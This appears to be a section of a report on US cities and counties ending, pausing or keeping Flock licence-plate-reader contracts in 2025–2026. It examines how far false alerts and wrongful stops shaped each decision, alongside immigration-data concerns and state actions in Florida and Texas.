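Five decisions have a known connection with false alerts, but in only two did the Institute record a false alert as a reason.

| Place | Decision | Was a false alert a stated reason? |
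|---|---|---|
| Oak Park, Illinois | Council ended the contract, 5 to 2, August 2025 | No |
| Los Angeles | Police let the agreement lapse, July 2026 | Not by the police |
| Farmington, Arkansas | Contract not renewed, August 2026 | Yes, with one other reason |
| Plymouth, Minnesota | Council ended the contract, 6 to 1, September 2026 | Raised in the debate; the majority's reasons are unclear |
| Cumberland, Rhode Island | Council ended the contract, 6 to 1, October 2026 | Yes, through a lawsuit |

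### Oak Park changes its mind

In 2024, after the oversight committee had reported 15 mistaken stops, Oak Park's board of trustees voted 4 to 3 to renew the contract for its eight cameras. On August 5, 2025, the board voted to cancel it. The cameras stopped taking pictures at 6:43 the next evening, according to *Oak Park terminates Flock license plate reader contract* (2025).

Between the two votes, Illinois began investigating whether police from other states had illegally searched the state's license plate data. One search was for a Texas woman who investigators believed had had an abortion. Flock maintained that it was a lawful search for a missing person. Oak Park's police chief, Shatonya Johnson, had told trustees that police in Palos Heights, a Chicago suburb, had run 28 statewide searches that included Oak Park's data and had given an immigration violation as the reason.

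The four trustees who led the majority cited privacy, distrust of Flock and the risk that the cameras would help immigration enforcement, but said they trusted the village's police. Two others, Jim Taglia and Cory Wesley, wanted to switch the cameras off for 90 days and hear from the police before deciding. Wesley accepted that "the potential for harm is real" and said outsiders had used Illinois cameras in ways he hadn't anticipated a year earlier. Trustee Jenna Leving Jacobson replied that a 90-day pause would not stop Flock from using the data it already had.

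Village president Vicki Scaman complained that the board had failed its professional staff. She voted for both motions once it was clear that the cancellation would pass, making the result 5 to 2.

Eder (2025), who voted with the majority, wrote in *Why I voted to cancel Flock cameras* that more than 99 per cent of Flock's alerts in Oak Park led to no police action. He used this figure to argue that the cameras were not very useful. It is weak evidence of how many alerts were wrong, because the village's police lacked the officers to follow up most of them.

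Wesley's remark about what he had not anticipated is the best clue to why the result changed. Trustees had the evidence of mistaken stops for both votes but voted against the cameras only the second time. The board's membership had also changed with Eder's recent appointment.

### Los Angeles lets an agreement lapse

On July 10, 2026, the Los Angeles Police Department announced that it would not renew its three-year agreement with Flock, which covered 138 pole-mounted cameras. The inspector general's review, which included 161 accurate plate matches to cars that were not stolen, is dated the same day. 404 Media reported that the department dropped Flock partly because it was regularly investigating innocent people, and that the review "appears to have directly led" to the decision.

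The Los Angeles Police Department gave other reasons for letting its Flock contract expire. It wanted clarity about "privacy, data ownership and security", according to *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* (Percy, 2026). Its chief information officer, Dean Gialamas, cited "serious concerns around civil liberties and civil rights issues". The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General found that the old agreement let Flock use recordings and data from its service for any purpose.

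Pressure over the data also began before the review came out. A May council motion (City of Los Angeles, 2026) warned that surveillance systems with broad data sharing could expose residents to harm, and noted that the Flock agreement was up for reconsideration.

The review probably influenced the department, but more through its criticism of missing contracts than through what it reported about the 161 cars. The alerts for those cars came from Axon cameras inside police vehicles, and the department kept those cameras.

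Four days after the announcement, Chief Jim McDonnell told the Police Commission that plate readers were "a very valuable investigative tool", and the department confirmed that it was negotiating a new deal with Flock. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *LAPD was one of Flock Safety’s biggest government customers* that the new contract would give the department ownership of all the data and forbid Flock to pass it on or train AI with it. Flock was keeping the existing plate reads in the cloud, and police could regain access to them if the two sides agreed.

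In *Councilmember Ysabel Jurado Issues Statement Following LAPD’s Pause of Flock Safety* (Los Angeles Council District 14, 2026), Jurado called the decision a pause. That is the better word, although the agreement did expire. The Institute does not list Los Angeles among its cancellations.

False alerts did come up in the debate over what should come next. Los Angeles Council District 13's *What the Flock is going on with Mass Surveillance in LA?* (2026) told residents about the 161 cars and warned that officers could mistake a law-abiding driver for a dangerous suspect. It also reported that the Police Commission now requires public input and a commission vote before the department signs a plate-reader contract with any company. That requirement could matter more for false alerts than the lapse did, because the Axon contract covering the in-car readers was also due to expire, on July 31.

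### Farmington, Plymouth and Cumberland

Farmington's police recommended ending the contract partly because of a false hit. It is unclear from the Institute's entry whose plate was involved, whether officers stopped anyone, or whether the false hit mattered more than the cameras that pointed at private property. Elsewhere in Arkansas, the Institute had sent the town of Greers Ferry a letter demanding that it move a camera aimed at a home. Greers Ferry also gave up its cameras in August.

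Plymouth's council voted on September 22, less than three months after four police cars boxed in Joel Feder's borrowed Range Rover. Feder was on his way to a fishing trip in Canada on the day of the vote. *My City Just Banned Flock After I Was Wrongfully Stopped* (Feder, 2026) relies on local news and on a reader, Doug Maltby, who attended a two-hour study session and the three-hour meeting that followed.

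Chief Fadden of the Plymouth police argued at the study session that the cameras helped solve crimes and keep people safe. Somebody asked about Feder's stop, and Fadden had a slide ready that he had planned to show only if asked. He also said that Plymouth had stopped sharing its reads with about 36 other departments after hearing of immigration searches in counties farther north.

Only the mayor, Jeff Wosje, voted to keep the contract. He said he was weighing residents' safety against "basically the bad PR that Flock has" and was willing to accept some criticism for supporting the police. He faced an election in November against the deputy mayor, Clark Gregor, who had voted to cancel.

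Feder doesn't quote any of the six members who voted to cancel, so we can only infer how much his stop influenced them. It probably had some effect, because it had put the city in the national news, the council had asked for a report on it, and the chief expected questions about it. But Plymouth had also been worried enough about immigration searches to stop sharing camera data with its neighbours, and Wosje's phrase about bad publicity would apply to both the stop and the searches.

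Cumberland has the clearest link between a lawsuit and a vote to remove cameras, since its council voted after a false-arrest suit over the town's plate readers. Unlike a complaint, a lawsuit gives a council a financial reason to remove cameras, because the town could have to pay damages. Aurora's $1.9 million settlement is an extreme example, but even a small claim could cost more than a small town's cameras.

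Two other decisions, including one in Albany, California, suggest that the official reasons omit some false alerts. Albany Councilman Robin López told colleagues that his own plate had been "falsely run as a stolen vehicle by another agency using Flock". *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that he had asked for a new plate because he feared being tracked. The council then rejected a contract for replacement cameras, with four votes against it and one abstention. Most of the debate was about immigration enforcement and surveillance, and the Institute's entry for Albany gives only the dates.

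In Gunnison, Colorado, an officer held a mother and two teenagers at gunpoint on September 27 after two database checks had found nothing. According to the Institute's entry for that month, the police and the sheriff were both cancelling their contracts over "community concerns". The county had voted before the stop, so the stop can't explain the sheriff's decision, but it may well have contributed to the police decision.

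### Florida's permits and Texas's money

Two states pushed cities towards removing cameras without banning them outright. Florida did this through permits. A camera beside a state road stands on the state's right of way, the strip of public land that includes the road and its verges, and needs a permit from the Florida Department of Transportation. In August 2026, the department revoked the permits for plate readers, so local councils could no longer keep them there even if they wanted to.

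At least eight of the Institute's entries cite this change in state policy. Okaloosa County's sheriff announced in August that his office would remove all its plate readers. Panama City, Live Oak and the counties of Leon, Wakulla, Franklin and Liberty followed in September. They could presumably have moved some cameras to local roads or private land, but state roads tend to carry the traffic police most want to watch.

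Oviedo, where gun-detection software had mistaken a pupil's clarinet for a rifle, also removed its cameras after the change. The permits were unrelated to that software, which runs on a school's own cameras.

In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered state agencies to stop funding Flock cameras and halted new installations along state roads. Cities that depended on state grants then had to pay for their cameras themselves or give them up. Hewitt ended its contract, Plano disabled its cameras, and the sheriff of Stephens County cancelled an installation before it began.

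League City, Texas, kept its 55 cameras running after Abbott's order until its residents had voted. Neither state's action directly affected plate readers in police cars. These readers need no roadside permit, and Abbott's order, as local news described it, did not mention them.

### El Paso reverses a vote

Early in 2026, El Paso city representative Chris Canales proposed that the city stop using networked plate readers. He lost by 6 votes to 2. On September 15, he and a colleague, Josh Acevedo, tried again, and the council voted 8 to 0 to remove the whole system of 150 cameras.

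Tricarico (2026) reports in *El Paso City Council votes to remove Flock cameras, prohibit new contracts* that, in the meantime, Abbott had frozen state funding and the city's police had stopped using the cameras that the state paid for. Canales said Flock had shown itself "to be untrustworthy as a company". The police chief still defended the cameras, saying that they sped up investigations and that his department used them under strict oversight.

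The council gave the city manager 60 days to have the cameras removed. If any were still up after that, the city would cover them with opaque bags for another 30 days. In a second unanimous vote, the council told the manager not to sign a contract for similar cameras with any company unless the council directed it. Without that vote, the city could have replaced Flock with a competitor and kept a nearly identical network.

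### League City asks its voters

League City, a suburb of Houston with about 120,000 residents, voted on November 3, 2026, on whether to continue using the cameras. Unofficial results showed 25,436 votes (54 per cent) against and 21,673 in favour. Percival (2026), in *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras*, described the vote as the first of its kind in Texas.

The ballot described the question as "a nonbinding statement of voter preference", but the council had unanimously agreed in October to respect the result and to remove or cover the cameras within 72 hours of its certification. Mayor Nick Long, who had proposed the referendum, said of the cameras, "They definitely work, and they definitely have privacy concerns." He mentioned a missing 15-year-old the cameras had helped find.

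League City's result was much closer than most of the autumn's council votes. El Paso's council voted unanimously and Plymouth's almost unanimously, while 46 per cent of League City's voters wanted to keep their cameras. A town may therefore be divided even when its council votes overwhelmingly one way. League City's result is also close to the national polls, in which opponents usually lead by a modest margin.

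Voters in York, Maine, approved a stricter measure at about the same time. The measure, which began with a residents' petition, requires the town to take down its plate readers and get voters' approval for any future surveillance technology. York had already paused its cameras while it waited for the referendum.

### San Diego switches off its streetlights

San Diego's council voted unanimously in November 2026 to end a programme with about 500 cameras on streetlights. Ubicquia supplied the cameras, and Flock supplied the software that read the plates. The agreement cost $2 million a year. Police chief Scott Wahl said his department would work with the supplier to turn the system off within 24 hours (KOGO News, *City Votes To Turn Off 500 Flock Cameras*, 2026). The city plans to remove the cameras by February 1 (Ludy, *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras*, 2026).

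San Diego had one of the most serious known errors. Hugo Parra spent weeks in jail over a red Alfa Romeo that could not have been the wanted car, and he and Ariel Beltran sued the city three months before the vote. KOGO News nevertheless attributes the decision to concern about the Trump administration's immigration crackdown and to public mistrust of how police used the technology. The Parra case could be part of that mistrust. The council also had good reason not to cite the case as proof that the system went wrong while the city was defending the lawsuit.

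### Councils that kept their cameras

Some councils heard similar arguments and kept their cameras. Richmond, California, had switched its cameras off, but its council voted 4 to 3 in March 2026 to turn them back on and extend the Flock contract to the end of the year. The mayor voted against. Contra Costa News (2026) reported that the city would invite bids from suppliers in the meantime.

Oklahoma City renewed its contract in August but attached rules for the first time in three years. The rules cover data sharing, how long police keep the reads, permitted uses, network expansion and an end date for the programme, according to Okla City Free Press' *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras* (2026). Police chief Ron Bacy said the cameras had been useful in local investigations. The outlet mentions false identifications among the causes of public anger, but none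 of the rules it lists covers how officers check an alert.

In Park Ridge, Illinois, Alderman John Moran missed the July vote on a new contract and asked the council in August to reopen the debate. The Daily Herald reported that his motion failed on a 3–3 tie, so the cameras stayed. Moran expects much closer scrutiny when the contract comes up for renewal next year.

A 3–3 tie had the opposite effect in Clawson, Michigan, where the motion was to renew the contract. A tied motion fails, so opponents of the cameras do better when a contract is about to expire and supporters need a majority to renew it than when opponents need a majority to reopen a contract that is already running.

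### Covered cameras and prepaid contracts

Cameras may stay on their poles for weeks or months after a vote to remove them. Flock owns and installs much of the equipment, and a city may have to wait for the company to collect it. In the meantime, a passing driver can't tell whether a camera is on.

Dayton, Ohio, covered all 72 of its cameras with black bin bags in June 2026. Rogelberg reported that the cameras were already off, but that officials wanted to reassure residents after police found that outside agencies had run more than 7,000 searches related to immigration enforcement. The bags would also stop a working camera from reading plates or producing alerts.

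A city may also bear the cost of cameras after it stops using them. Columbia Heights, Minnesota, took down its five movable cameras and covered its seven fixed ones with bags. Its contract had renewed automatically in May 2025 for another 24 months, and the city had paid in advance. The city asked Flock for a refund and Flock refused, according to Northeaster's *Heights cancels contract with Flock*, so taxpayers are still bearing a $45,000 cost for cameras the city no longer uses.

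### Private and neighbouring cameras

A council can end only its own contract. In Liberty Hill, Texas, the council voted unanimously on September 9 to remove the city's seven cameras at once. *Liberty Hill to remove Flock cameras* (Schwalm, 2026) notes that the vote did not affect cameras owned by businesses and homeowners' associations in the area. One council member, Diane Williams, said she trusted the local police but worried about where the data went. The vote may address only part of her worry, because the private cameras remain.

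Neighbouring governments can disagree as well. The city of Newburgh, New York, voted to end its contract, but the separate town of Newburgh, next door, still uses the cameras. Asheville, North Carolina, cancelled its contract, but cameras from other municipalities remain inside its limits. In Ohio, the city of Athens ended its contract in October, although Athens County had renewed its own.

A driver in one of these places will pass fewer cameras but may still trigger a false alert, because the remaining cameras, including those just outside the city, can check the same national hot list.

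### New suppliers, and the readers in police cars

Switching to another company may give the city firmer control of its data under a new contract, and better cameras may misread fewer plates. But the new cameras will still flag a recovered car if nobody has removed it from the hot list.

Several councils have ruled out switching to another supplier. Albany's council rejected a proposed Motorola replacement with 24 cameras instead of 34, even though the city had sought suppliers with a record of transparency. Councilman John Miki said he wanted officers to have the right tools, but that residents did not trust the companies or the people who might access the data. Englewood, Colorado, turned down Axon cameras when it cancelled its Flock contract, and Tempe, Arizona, announced that it would not look for another provider. In Plymouth, Feder could not establish whether another company's readers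 would replace Flock's.

Votes about pole cameras may also leave the plate readers in police cars in place. Los Angeles had about 1,945 plate readers when its Flock agreement lapsed, and only 138 of them (7 per cent) were Flock cameras. The police department kept the rest, including about 1,640 in or on police cars.

If the department had let its Flock agreement lapse a year earlier, officers would still have received the alerts for all 161 cars that were not stolen.
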